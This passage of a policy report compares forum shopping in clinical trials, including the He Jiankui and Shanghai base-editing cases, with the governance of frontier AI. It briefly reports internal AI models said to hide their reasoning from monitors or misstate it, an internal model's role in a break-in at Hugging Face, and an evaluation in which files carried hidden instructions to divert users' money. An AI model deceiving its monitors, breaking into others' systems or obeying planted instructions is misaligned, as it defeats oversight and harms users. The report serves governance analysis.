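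Other problems are harder to excuse. Of the 33 trials whose planned completion date had passed, three were still listed as "not yet recruiting" and seven as "recruiting". For one trial of edited immune cells for lung cancer, the registry recorded no deaths, but the journal article reported that 11 of the 12 participants had died of their tumors within two years. Someone reading only the registry would have thought that everyone survived.

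The registry that lists a trial is a poor guide to who oversees it. Only 12 of the 81 trials were in the Chinese registry alone, so most of the 39 trials run in China had an entry on ClinicalTrials.gov. The American government runs that site, but a listing there does not mean that an American regulator has reviewed the trial.

### Newer counts

Later counts use different sources and do not repeat the test of WHO's filter. *Current trends of clinical trials involving CRISPR/Cas systems* (2023) found 87 trials on ClinicalTrials.gov and 11 others through WHO's platform, so the platform does add trials to those in the American registry. *CRISPR CLIP* (2024) puts the United States ahead of China, with 35 trials to 30. The 2020 sample would suggest the opposite order, so the ranking evidently depends on which trials a researcher counts.

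The most recent count covers ClinicalTrials.gov alone. Li and Li (2026), in *Individualized and Platform-Designated Gene-Editing Studies in the Registered Clinical Record*, searched it on September 17, 2026, and found 212 records. Of these, 148 were trials that gave people an editing treatment, and ten of those had posted results. The false matches included a malaria parasite engineered with CRISPR and a gene-edited food. The search also found a cancer trial with a base-edited cell product that has a second entry. That entry calls the product only "genetically modified", so a filter that looks for editing terms would miss it.

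Some treatments never get a registry entry. In February 2025, doctors in Philadelphia gave an infant with a severe metabolic disorder a base editor made for his mutation. They used the FDA's procedure for treating a single patient with an unapproved drug, which is clinical care rather than a trial. Although the FDA and an ethics board had both examined the plan, anybody relying on registries to follow genome editing would have missed one of the best-known cases in the field.

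### The entry for He Jiankui's trial

He Jiankui registered his experiment on edited embryos because he wanted to publish it. *Nature* requires researchers to register trials on people before they submit a paper. MIT Technology Review reports that He posted his trial to the Chinese registry on November 8, 2018, after the twins' birth, with a description, an ethics approval and genetic data. Under the registry's rules, he should have registered the trial before the first participant joined, and he had been recruiting couples since 2017.

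The Chinese registry rejected the trial. Sixth Tone's *Scientist Dodged Questions on Ethics of Gene-Editing Experiment*, republished from the Chinese magazine Caixin, reports that the registry told He on November 8 that his application did not meet its requirements. By November 28, He had not answered its questions about ethics review, consent, design and funding. The registry updated the entry on November 30. Its reason for the rejection, according to Wei (2018) in *China Gene-Editing Scientist's Project Rejected For WHO Database*, was that the applicants could not provide participants' data for review. Two years later, Jurić and her colleagues found the entry still in the registry, marked as withdrawn.

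Reporters found the registry entry and revealed the experiment on November 25, while the application was still incomplete. They could do so because the registry made entries public before checking them. The news would probably have come out soon anyway, since the Associated Press was preparing its own article, but He Jiankui, whose paper was under review at *Nature*, had lost control of how the world would hear about the twins. Reporters soon found another late entry, for a project to edit a different gene, PCSK9, in embryos (BioCentury, *Trial registry shows He targeting PCSK9 in human embryos*).

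Readers could not rely on the entry. It indicated that a hospital ethics committee had signed the approval, but South China Morning Post's *Chinese scientists condemn ‘crazy’ and ‘unethical’ gene-editing experiment* quotes a former medical director of the hospital who denied signing it. Investigators later concluded that He Jiankui had forged the papers. The entry was still useful to reporters because it revealed that the experiment existed.

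### The death in Shanghai

In November 2026 China dismissed two researchers over a somatic editing trial whose only participant was a six-year-old girl with a mutation that slowed her development. *A couple paid more than $800,000 for a gene-editing therapy* (Borrell, 2026) reports that doctors at Xinhua Hospital in Shanghai treated her in late March 2025 by infusing her spinal fluid with viruses carrying a base editor. She died seven days later of a severe immune reaction. Her parents had contributed $860,000.

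The researchers had registered the trial on time. Li and Li describe a matching ClinicalTrials.gov entry for a base editor targeting one mutation in one patient in China. The entry first appeared on March 5, 2025, about three weeks before the treatment. WHO's platform imports data from ClinicalTrials.gov, so the entry should have appeared there too.

The hospital's ethics committee had also approved the trial, and Chinese rules let major hospitals test some new therapies after local review, without going to the national drug regulator. But CRISPR Medicine News' *Brain-directed gene editing ends in death* reports that the committee approved the trial before it had seen the final toxicology report, and that all four monkeys in the toxicology study had developed moderate to severe liver damage. Impact Ethics' *The M Case* (2026) argues that the committee appears to have been a rubber stamp and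 should have rejected the plan outright.

The hospital's ethics board later concluded that the treatment had caused the death, according to KEYT, a California television station. The hospital paid a modest fine, and nobody told the public. When Borrell's investigation appeared in July 2026, the trial's entry had gone more than a year without an update. By September it listed the trial as terminated because of the participant's death. The entry had been public for 16 months, but people learned of the death because the parents were angry and decided to talk.

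*Nature* did not catch it either. In February 2026 it had published the team's animal experiments in a paper that mentioned neither the girl nor her parents' money. Retraction Watch (2026) quotes a deputy editor as saying that the journal never received any information about a planned trial in people. The registration rule that had exposed He Jiankui applies only to papers about trials on people, so the Shanghai team could submit its paper on mice and monkeys without pointing the editors to a registry.

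The serious penalties came 20 months after the girl's treatment. The Straits Times' *China fires researchers after child dies in gene-editing trial* (2026) reports that the authorities fired the two scientists leading the study and barred them from government research projects for five years. CBS News' *6-year-old girl dies in gene-editing trial, leading to scientist's firing* (2026) identifies one of them as Zilong Qiu, the lead researcher. Others lost their posts or received demotions and warnings. Investigators found no fabricated data. They did find that the team had not flagged warning signs in the monkeys or disclosed conflicts of interest, and that the consent documents had not highlighted the risk of death.

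After Borrell's report in July, two more deaths came to light in Chinese trials of therapies from the companies Huidagene and RiboX. In August two American lawmakers cited all three deaths when they urged the FDA to examine data from China more closely. New Chinese rules, in force since May 2026, limit such trials to top hospitals and increase the penalties for violations. But China still has two routes to a first trial in people, one of which bypasses the national regulator. Robin Lovell-Badge, a British geneticist who served on WHO's committee, told BioNews that the hospital may have been too keen to be first.

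### Registries as advertising, and the committee's remedies

A registry can also lend credibility to the clinics it is supposed to expose. In its 2021 recommendations, WHO's committee warned that some stem cell clinics had registered procedures they planned to sell as if these were properly approved trials. The procedures had little or no scientific basis, and there was little sign that any trial would take place, but an entry in an official database made them look legitimate to desperate patients. Not every registry requires ethics approval before it publishes an entry. A clinic selling genome editing could do the same, and WHO's filter would copy its entry into WHO's own registry.

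The committee proposed four remedies. WHO should list only trials with ethics approval, and national registries should ask for proof of it. Registries should attach a standard keyword, such as "human genome editing", so searches do not depend on researchers' choice of words. A small panel of experts should monitor the entries. WHO should also publicly flag trials that raise concerns.

Requiring proof of approval would have done little in the two Chinese cases. He Jiankui's certificate was forged, and the Shanghai team had a real approval from a committee that had not seen the toxicology report. If WHO had strictly required an approval number or date in 2020, it would have had to drop 68 of the 81 trials in the study by Jurić and her colleagues until the researchers supplied one, and most of those trials were presumably legitimate. Removing an unapproved trial protects patients from a misleading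 advertisement, but it also hides the trial from everybody else, including regulators, who would want to find it.

Public flags avoid this problem because the entry stays visible with a warning attached, but they depend on the expert panel acting quickly. In the Shanghai case, the panel would have had about three weeks to notice that a hospital planned to edit a child's brain cells, which no one had done before. Registry entries do not normally include animal data, so the panel would also have had to ask the researchers for the monkey results, and they could have declined.

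WHO shows little sign of having adopted any of this. In a July 2021 announcement, which Science Africa reprinted, WHO promised a small expert committee to consider how to monitor trials of concern. In June 2026, the registry's page mentioned no such committee, no flags and no check on ethics approval. It still had the search filter that WHO had built before the recommendations. WHO may have asked national registries, without announcing it, to add the keyword, but the entries that Li and Li examined in 2026 still described editing in inconsistent terms.

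### What exposure can do about forum shopping

A registry relies on other people to act on what it reveals. In the sponsor's model, it can raise *p*, the chance of detection, but not the penalty *S*. The sponsor earned 82 abroad and 75 at home, before any penalty. With a modest fine of 5, the sponsor does better abroad even if detection is certain. With a penalty of 100, a chance of detection just above 7% is enough to keep the trial at home.

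| Case | Public entry | Review | How the public found out |
|---|---|---|---|
| He Jiankui, 2018 | After the twins' birth | Forged ethics approval | Reporters found the entry within 17 days |
| Shanghai, 2025 | About three weeks before treatment | Hospital committee only | The parents spoke to reporters 16 months later |
| Philadelphia, 2025 | None | FDA and an ethics board | The doctors published the case |

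These cases give no sign that registered research is better reviewed. The Philadelphia team had no registry entry even though its review was the strictest, and the Shanghai team registered on time even though its committee failed. Whether problems were exposed also depended on luck. A reporter happened to look at the Chinese registry in November 2018, but nobody with the power to intervene seems to have questioned the Shanghai entry in March 2025.

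The country is the most useful part of an entry against forum shopping. Regulators can see that a company from a strict jurisdiction is working in a lenient one, ask it why, and later refuse its data. This only works on sponsors who register, and most of those want a license or a publication. A fertility clinic selling edited embryos to private customers needs neither, and may register only if the entry helps it attract patients.

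Even when a registry entry is complete and honest, the host country decides whether to stop the trial. Both Chinese cases ended in punishment because the researchers, hospitals and patients were all under Chinese jurisdiction, and the authorities were embarrassed enough to act. If an American company registered a trial of embryo editing in Honduras, the FDA could read the entry but not stop the trial, and WHO could only repeat that the work was irresponsible. The Honduran government would have to decide whether to intervene.

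## How moving frontier AI work differs from moving a clinical trial

A trial in Honduras takes place where the patients are, so the Honduran government can stop it. Frontier AI work rarely has a single location. A company may be incorporated in Delaware and have researchers in San Francisco and London, chips in Indiana, and users anywhere with an internet connection. It can move some of these and leave the rest, and a government that regulates one part may have no authority over the others.

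### What a developer can move

| Part of the work | What ties it to a place | What does not |
|---|---|---|
| Incorporation | Tax, securities law, agreements with investors | The company can re-register without moving people or chips |
| Staff | Homes, visas, nearby colleagues and rivals | Remote work, offices in several countries |
| Training | Chips, electric power, data centers | Engineers can run the job from another country |
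| Testing | Chips, and specialist laboratories for some tests | Testers can reach the model over the internet |
| Internal use | Chips | Employees can log in from anywhere, and the company can copy the weights to another site |
| Public release | Customers and the law where they live | Anyone can download weights that a developer publishes |

The *weights* are the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone with a copy and enough chips can run the model.

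Training is the hardest part to move because it needs the most chips in one place. Since 2022, 72% of the world's AI computing power has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026) reports that the American share of new capacity rose to 78% in the first half of 2026. The largest AI data center, SpaceX's Colossus 2, is in Tennessee. Huawei's site at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, one of China's largest, has about 7% of Colossus 2's capacity. Europe is further behind. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) estimates that all of Europe's major publicly reported AI data centers together have less computing power than the one Amazon runs for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana.

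Phillips-Robins and colleagues also modeled what makes a country attractive for a data center. The most important factor was how soon the site could start running. A year's delay would cost a 100-megawatt American site more than $500 million, over 5% of its total value. Doubling the price of electricity would cost it less. The United States and the United Arab Emirates rank highest because large projects finish fastest there, and Germany, which has the longest timelines, ranks last. The rules that affect these timelines are mostly about permits and grid connections. A safety rule would influence the choice of site mainly if it delayed the opening, which would cost roughly $40 million a month.

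Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) explains that OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of their hardware and rent the rest from cloud companies. Renting makes it easier to move, but only if another provider has enough spare capacity. At the end of 2025, OpenAI was using the equivalent of about 1.7 million Nvidia H100s, a standard AI chip. CNAS (2026), a security think tank in Washington, calls chip production a binding constraint on new computing capacity. A country with no safety rules therefore has little to offer a developer that wants to train a frontier model unless it also has chips.

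A finished model is far easier to move. The Chinese company Moonshot announced its Kimi K3 model on July 16, 2026, and published the weights eleven days later. At one byte each, the model's 2.8 trillion parameters would take up 2.8 terabytes, which a commercial line running at 10 gigabits a second could carry in under 40 minutes. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) points out that after the release of DeepSeek's R1, another Chinese model with public weights, no single American laboratory's release process controlled access to capable reasoning models. Nobody can recall weights that thousands of people have downloaded, whereas a government can halt a drug trial partway through.

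When a company keeps the weights and sells access over the internet, its home government has more control, of a kind the FDA never had over a clinic in Peru. In June 2026 the United States ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic called the order disproportionate and disabled both models worldwide (Stanciuc 2026, *US order to block foreign access to Anthropic’s top models*). Access began to return on July 1, after the Commerce Department lifted the controls (Stanciuc, *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*).

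### A model can be valuable without anyone's acceptance

A drug that no regulator will license earns its maker very little, but an AI developer can use a model for its own research as soon as training ends. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) draws on conversations with more than two dozen people familiar with the debates inside the two companies. They said that both companies have unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, that many employees doubt these can be released safely, and that some people want to keep future frontier models for internal use only. An Anthropic mathematician has already used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which had been open for more than 150 years.

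The sponsor's model needs one change to fit this case. Split the value V into a part I, which the developer gets from using the model itself, and a part R, which depends on release:

payoff = I + aR − C − M − pS

For a drug, I is close to zero, so an acceptance condition puts almost all of the drug's value at risk. The table uses the same numbers as before: a total value of 100, compliance costs of 20 under strict rules and 8 under light ones, a moving cost of 5, and an acceptance condition that lowers a from 0.95 to 0.50 for work done under the light rules.

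| Part of the value that depends on release | Payoff under strict rules | Payoff under light rules |
|---|---|---|
| 100, roughly as with a drug | 75 | 37 |
| 50 | 77.5 | 62 |
| 10 | 79.5 | 82 |

The condition stops working once R falls below about 16. In the last row, the developer could avoid the stricter rules without moving. If it stayed at home and skipped the release, it would earn 90 − 8, which is also 82. In medicine, a sponsor avoids strict review by crossing a border, but an AI developer may be able to avoid it by not selling the model.

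Nobody outside the companies knows how large I is. About half of OpenAI's computing power in 2025 went to research and training rather than to serving customers, but much of that research was meant to produce models for sale. Developers also need revenue. OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on computing in 2026, and a company that sold nothing would depend entirely on investors to pay such bills. A developer therefore seems more likely to delay a release for a long time than to keep a model secret permanently. It would use the model internally for some months and then release it, or sell narrower products built on it. But several months is a long time in this field, and the acceptance condition would have no effect during that period.

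Those months can also be dangerous for outsiders. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that "[k]eeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." In July 2026 OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) quotes OpenAI's finding that an "internal-only research model" had the broadest confirmed role in the break-in.

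Driving away frontier AI work protects a country less than driving away a clinical trial. When a drug trial moves from Boston to Lima, most of the physical risk moves to patients in Lima. But a model moved from a data center in Virginia to one in Abu Dhabi can still attack a computer in Virginia. A strict country therefore has more reason to care about other countries' rules than it does in medicine, while a lenient host bears only a small part of the risk it accepts.

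### The European Union's acceptance condition

The EU's AI Act is the closest AI counterpart to the FDA's rule on foreign data. It applies to general-purpose models on the European market wherever the developer trained them, and it imposes extra duties for models trained with more than 10^25 computing operations. Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate these models, restrict access to them, and fine their providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, as Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*.

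The Act is weaker than the FDA's rule in one respect, because a developer can launch a model in Europe without a license and the Commission has to step in afterward, whereas a drug stays off the American market until the FDA approves it. The fines are also modest for companies of this size. A company with a turnover of €10 billion would pay at most €300 million, less than the estimated cost of opening a mid-sized data center a year late. The power to restrict access is the bigger threat, at least to a company with many European customers.

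It is unsettled whether the Act covers models that a company uses only internally, but Andrš argues that companies cannot assume it doesn't. One of the Act's recitals excludes models used for purely internal processes, but only if those processes are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. An internal model that writes most of the code for a product sold in Europe could well fall outside that exclusion. Even if the Act did cover such a model, the Commission would have to know the model existed before it could enforce the rules.

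### Evidence that rules change what developers do

The best evidence concerns late releases. GovAI's *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK* examined 375 language model releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. It found that 11% reached the EU later than the United States or not at all, as did 7% in the UK. Of the 68 cases (which seem to count the EU and the UK separately), GovAI tentatively attributes 56 mainly to regulation and nine to other causes, such as a shortage of computing power or missing language support. Meta held back the most, with about 26% of its releases late or absent in the EU.

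Data protection law was the main obstacle, especially the rules on training with personal data. GovAI found no strong evidence that the AI Act had delayed anything, but the Act's rules for general-purpose models had been in force for only ten months of the period and were not yet enforceable. The delays also became rarer, and in the first five months of 2026 no publicly released model reached Europe late.

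These figures should be read with care because GovAI worked from public sources, and a company with several reasons for a delay may prefer to cite the regulator. Commentary is often less careful. A Fortune article (2025) blamed Europe's "stringent legal landscape" for the late arrival of OpenAI's video tool Sora, Google's Gemini, Microsoft's Copilot and others, without separating the law from other causes. Europe may not be the cause of a delay at all. Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, months later* (2026) appeared in September, after the American order had cut off foreign users in June, and GovAI suggests that American security concerns may now be the greater barrier.

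A developer that delays releasing a product in Europe, the stricter market, still does the same work in the same place. European users lose access for a while, but nobody comes under weaker review as a result, so the delay is not forum shopping in the sense used for drug trials.

Threats to leave are easy to find but hard to interpret, because a company that wants a weaker law has reason to say it might leave whether or not it would. In May 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the company might stop operating in the EU if it could not comply with the AI Act, but within days he said it had no plans to leave. In August 2024 OpenAI warned that a California safety bill, SB 1047, would drive engineers and entrepreneurs out of the state. The bill's author, Scott Wiener, replied that the bill would cover any company doing business in California, wherever its headquarters were. The governor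 vetoed the bill the next month, so the warning was never tested.

There is very little public evidence that developers have moved training or testing abroad to escape safety rules. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (Faveri, Shank and colleagues, 2025) lists preventing "regulatory venue shopping" as one reason to align AI rules, but without measuring how often it happens. One explanation is that the leading American developers have had little to escape. As of late 2025, Faveri and colleagues knew of no federal law or regulation that applied to systems such as large language models. A strict American law would test whether developers move much better than anything that has happened so far.

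Rules can also weaken without anybody moving, as in the competition over early drug trials. Markeviciute (2026), in *Data protection rules slow LLM rollout in Europe, study says*, reports that the European Parliament is considering a package to make data rules more workable for AI development. John Lidiard, who co-wrote the GovAI study, told her that policymakers should consider delays when designing rules. That is reasonable advice, but it gives companies another reason to cause delays and draw attention to them.

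### How the background conditions compare

| Condition | Medical research | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed harms | Broad agreement on injury, death and lack of consent; long disputes over placebos | Experts disagree on how likely or how near the worst harms are |
| Measurable outcomes | Researchers can compare deaths or infections between groups | No test can yet certify that a model is safe |
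| Pace of change | ICH took five years to rewrite Good Clinical Practice | Four companies released a language model every eight days on average |
| Number of actors | Many sponsors and thousands of trial sites | A handful of leading developers, plus anyone who can run published weights |
| Secrecy | Inspectors can read patient records; registries list many trials | Developers increasingly withhold how they trained their best models |
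| Rivalry between states | The United States, Europe and Japan wrote the first common rules | The United States limits the AI chips that China can buy |

Measurement may be the most serious difference. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) describes the testing of models for dangerous capabilities as immature, because small changes to a prompt can alter the result and testers cannot anticipate every way a model might cause harm. It cites the UK's AI Security Institute, which said in 2024 that its evaluations could not certify a system as safe. Newer models have added another problem that drug trials do not share, since a drug has the same effect on the liver whether or not a regulator is watching. Mills's sources say the most advanced internal models sometimes hide their reasoning from human monitors or give them a false account of it.

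Good Clinical Practice suggests that this difference is not absolute, because much of the standard covers how people do the work, including who approved it, who kept the records and who reported the side effects. A regulator could ask an AI developer for the same information without having a perfect test of the model. But a clinical trial also produces a number, such as the share of babies with HIV in each group, that the regulator can use to judge whether the drug works, and an AI regulator would have the records without a comparable result.

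The speed of AI development causes trouble for any written standard. Scholefield and colleagues cite a proposal to revise the computing thresholds in AI rules as often as every couple of months. The WMA took 30 months to complete its latest revision of the Declaration of Helsinki. At the average rate in GovAI's data, the four companies would have released more than 110 models in that time. Europe's AI law is already hard to adjust because it is cumbersome and politically difficult to change, according to a study described in the University of Exeter's *EU’s AI “guardrails” cannot absorb rapid changes in technology, study warns*.

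Frontier AI is easier to oversee than clinical trials mainly because it involves few actors. Epoch AI estimates that five companies own about 71% of the world's AI computing power, and Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* finds that industry produces over 90% of notable models. The FDA had 6,485 foreign trial sites to oversee in a single year. Inspectors could visit every large AI data center in the world several times a year if the host governments let them in. Secrecy removes part of this advantage, because the most capable systems are also the least transparent, according to Stanford HAI.

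The United States and China compete over both clinical trials and AI, but they see more at stake in AI. The American plan to win early drug trials back from China is openly competitive, yet China still applies the same version of Good Clinical Practice as the United States. Neither government thinks losing a Phase 1 trial would cost it a war, but many officials in both countries think of losing ground in AI in roughly those terms. That makes it harder for either government to accept a rule that might slow its own developers.

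### Whether the comparison misleads

A skeptic could argue that the medical precedent is worse than useless here. Common standards influenced drug companies because the companies needed a regulator in a rich market to accept their data, and even then there is only poor evidence that the standards kept trials from moving to places with weaker review. Frontier AI may be most dangerous before any release, when a regulator has nothing to accept. The harm can reach people in every country, and a single leak or open release can make it permanent. Governments that treated AI as they treated drug trials might spend a decade agreeing on documents, believing they had the problem under control, while companies used their strongest models in private.

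The best reply is that AI has a bottleneck medicine never had. A drug sponsor can find a clinic and willing patients in most countries, but a frontier developer needs enormous numbers of advanced chips, nearly all of which come from one foundry in Taiwan. Governments could therefore attach the condition to the chips instead of the finished product. In the model above, a developer without chips loses I as well as R, so it could not avoid the condition by keeping its AI system internal.

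*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes that an international organization certify countries, rather than companies, for meeting minimum standards of AI oversight. Participating states would ban imports of goods whose supply chains include AI from uncertified countries, and could also refuse to export specialized chips to those countries. To be certified, a country might have to write both restrictions into its own law, so that enforcement would be automatic unless states acted together to avoid it. A government that used weak rules to attract developers would risk losing access to both chips and export markets.

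The import ban looks less promising than the chip controls. Customs officers can identify a drug, but a mathematical proof or a piece of software may carry no trace of the model that produced it. The chip controls can be evaded too. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought the equivalent of between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100 chips into China by the end of 2025. Its middle estimate, 660,000, is slightly more than SpaceX's AI developer was using at that time. Smuggling on this scale could supply one serious competitor, but probably not several, and the buyers would pay more and wait longer than in an open market.

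A larger difficulty is that most of the chips are already in the United States, along with several of the leading developers. Chip controls could stop an American company from moving its training to a lenient country, but they would not make American rules stricter. The FDA could impose its standard on foreign clinics because it already held American trials to a comparable one. The United States would have to decide what it requires of Anthropic and OpenAI before it could credibly demand the same of developers abroad.

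## What an AI regime could take from the way medical standards are written and adopted

Governments can agree on how to test an AI model before they agree on what to require of its developer. ICH guidelines similarly set out how companies should run a stability study or a trial, while each regulator still decides which drugs to license. But ICH's founders wanted to end repeated testing, and AI developers face few compulsory tests that could be repeated. Even the American tests of models' hacking abilities, which the White House finalized in August 2026, are voluntary (Stanciuc 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*). Developers therefore have less to gain from common rules than drug companies had in 1990, though this would change if several large markets made testing compulsory.

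None of the main proposals for international AI rules names ICH as its model. Trager and colleagues look to civil aviation, shipping and anti-money-laundering efforts. Faveri and colleagues study nanotechnology, European environmental data, telecommunications and the web. The World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025) comes closest to medicine because one of its models is WHO's rules on reporting epidemics. Its other models are nuclear safety, climate science and trade.

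### Principles in one text, methods in another

The short Declaration of Helsinki sets out the principles of medical research, and longer texts such as Good Clinical Practice set out the working methods. This separation lets regulators rewrite the rules on monitoring a trial without reopening the debate about consent.

The nearest AI counterpart to the Declaration is the Paris Call, which the French presidency published on November 9, 2026 (Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026)). About 50 people, including heads of government, researchers and leaders of the major AI companies, joined the talks in Paris and online, according to Open Magazine's *Macron Sets Out Three AI Safety Priorities*. The text starts from the premise that no state, company or international organization can manage the risks alone (reproduced in Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security*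 (2026)).

Six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral, signed Macron's Paris Call. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that they promised outside testing "where appropriate", shared alerts about serious incidents, and ways to shut a model down. Google and Meta did not sign, nor did the United States and China, the two countries with the most AI computing power.

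The Paris Call sets no deadlines and no common limits on risk, and the French safety group CeSIA complained that it lacks enforcement. The Declaration of Helsinki has no penalties either, but its instructions are specific. A committee must approve a study before it begins, and anybody can check whether one did. The Paris Call's phrase "where appropriate" lets each company decide when to invite outside testers, so it would be very hard to show that a signatory had broken its promise. A better sentence would specify when, such as before a company releases a model or gives most of its staff access to it.

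At first, even a well-written statement of principles often serves mainly as good publicity for its signatories. The Declaration gained force when others adopted it, as the German Medical Association did in its professional code. A government that buys AI services could similarly make the Paris Call, or a firmer version of it, a condition of its contracts.

Two weeks after the Paris Call, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, backed by independent oversight (Al Jazeera, *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*, 2026). The WMA took more than a year just to revise a text that doctors already broadly accepted. In one year, governments could probably agree on principles and on who should continue the work, but probably not on test methods. One advantage of the UN is that the United States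 and China are both members. Both also belong to the G20, where Britain wants to raise international AI standards in 2027, according to Libnanews' *Sécurité internationale de l’IA* (2026).

### What standards bodies can write

ISO and IEC, two international bodies that write standards for all kinds of products and processes, are the obvious candidates to write the technical texts. Their joint AI committee has 45 participating countries and 25 observers. Roberts and Ziosi (2025) interviewed 50 standards experts for *Can we standardise the frontier of AI?* to find out how far such bodies could govern advanced AI, using bias in language models as their test case.

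They found that the standards bodies have good reputations and careful procedures, but that few companies adopt their AI standards. One exception is ISO/IEC 42001, on how an organization manages AI, which Anthropic and some others have begun to use. Adoption is low partly because an AI company can ignore a safety standard and still sell its model, whereas a railway that ignores the standard gauge cannot run its trains on other companies' tracks. Interviewees said that several leading developers, including OpenAI, were largely absent from the committees. Some older technology companies, by contrast, place experts on several national committees at once, which gives them influence over more than one country's vote.

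Speed is another problem, since an ISO standard takes 18, 24 or 36 months to develop. Some disagreements between countries, like the one over placebos, are also not technical, so a committee of engineers cannot settle them. For example, American practice treats a hiring process as suspect if one group's selection rate falls below 80% of the most favored group's rate. One interviewee said that deploying a system built to that rule would be illegal in Britain.

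Roberts and Ziosi conclude that standards bodies should keep to "trailing-edge" problems, which experts already understand well. ISO and IEC could write lasting rules about management and procedure, such as requiring a company to test for dangerous capabilities, keep the results and name the person responsible. Government AI institutes and industry groups such as MLCommons, which writes benchmarks, would supply the detailed tests and update them often. The standards bodies would form partnerships with these groups, partly to prevent companies and states from choosing whichever competing text suited them.

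Standards bodies have faster procedures. ISO and IEC, for example, can approve a specification that an outside group has already written. Roberts and Ziosi argue that this is still slow for AI, and that lighter scrutiny makes it easier for a company to push through a text that suits it. But their case rests on an unusually value-laden subject. Whether a model can break into a computer network is much closer to a question of fact than whether it is fair. Countries might therefore agree on a hacking test more easily than on a bias test, although the hacking test would probably go out of date sooner.

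The division of labor they recommend has partly come about. The EU has asked its own standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to write standards for the AI Act, and a company that follows those standards will be presumed to comply with the Act. These bodies are adopting some ISO/IEC texts but judged others inadequate for the purpose. The government institutes finished their first common guidance on testing in July 2026. The partnerships are less advanced. *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), from Britain's AI Security Institute, calls for continued coordination with standards bodies but describes no formal arrangement.

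### Governments and companies drafting together

The institutes' network began in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Its ten members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. China is not a member. After a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, the members renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and the United Kingdom became its coordinator (*Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*). The American member has promised to "advocate for U.S. interests" in the network's discussions, according to NIST (2026), the US standards agency.

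The network has published three joint tests. The third, on AI agents that plan and use tools, is the most relevant to frontier models. Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains*, describe how nine members took part, all except the United States. Britain led the work on cybersecurity and Singapore the work on fraud and leaks of sensitive information. (*Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025), an Australian government page, counts Japan as a leader too.)

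In Singapore's part, two models each attempted 156 tasks in each of nine languages. Some tasks were openly harmful, such as finding a fake passport. Others were harmless but led the agent to a file containing a hidden instruction to send the user's money to someone. The larger model behaved acceptably in 33% to 57% of tasks, depending on the language, and the smaller one in 14% to 35%.

These figures are a fairly weak measure of how dangerous the models were. Each model ran once per language, and with 156 tasks, chance alone could move a result near 46% by about eight points either way. An agent could also fail an innocent task by refusing it or by using a tool badly, so some of the failures reflect incompetence. The results are more useful for judging the method, which interested the institutes more. Two other models graded the agents, and they disagreed with human graders in 15% to 41%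 of cases, usually because they were too lenient. In one task, the agent had to move money out of stolen accounts, and the AI graders classed the request as harmless. A regulator could not let such a grader decide whether a company may release a model.

The network also has ICH's problem of unequal members. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) traced what each institute did in the three tests and found that the leaders always ran the models and built the analysis tools. Kenya contributed ten new fraud tasks to the third test, but there is no record that it ran a model in any of the three. There is no record that Canada did either, so money is not the whole explanation, and either country may have chosen its role. The AI graders were least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. The paper recommends that every participant get direct access to the models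 and lead at least one part of the work.

The network has fewer regulators than ICH and involves companies less. Most of its members can study a model but cannot keep it off the market. The European Commission is the main exception. Industry leaders attended the network's meeting in Seoul in July 2026, but developers are not members and do not negotiate its texts the way drug companies negotiate ICH guidelines.

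The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models is backed by a regulator, which the network mostly lacks. Independent experts wrote the code, with comments from companies, academics and civil society, and the Commission published it in July 2025. A developer that signs can use it to show that it meets its duties under the AI Act. Most of the leading American developers signed, but Meta refused. Because the code belongs to only one regulator, a developer that follows it has no assurance that the American or Japanese government will accept the same tests.

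Letting companies help draft standards is riskier in AI than in medicine. ICH's industry associations represent many companies with different products, whereas three or four AI developers could agree on a test they all expect to pass. But outsiders would struggle to write a good test without the developers, who know how they trained their models and what the unreleased ones can do. An AI body could copy ICH's rule that only regulators adopt the final text, and also include independent testers and civil society in the working groups from the start.

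### Antitrust law and agreements on safety

Drug companies can discuss test methods at ICH with relatively little antitrust risk because regulators run the process and adopt the results. AI developers that make safety agreements among themselves take a bigger risk. American antitrust law forbids competitors from agreeing to restrain trade unreasonably, and an agreement to release models more slowly looks much like an agreement to limit supply.

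On September 18, 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI on roughly this theory. They allege that the companies' leaders made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting a slowdown in AI development (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, 2026). That may be hard to prove, since executives can express the same opinion publicly without having made an agreement. But even a weak lawsuit can make company lawyers wary of further meetings.

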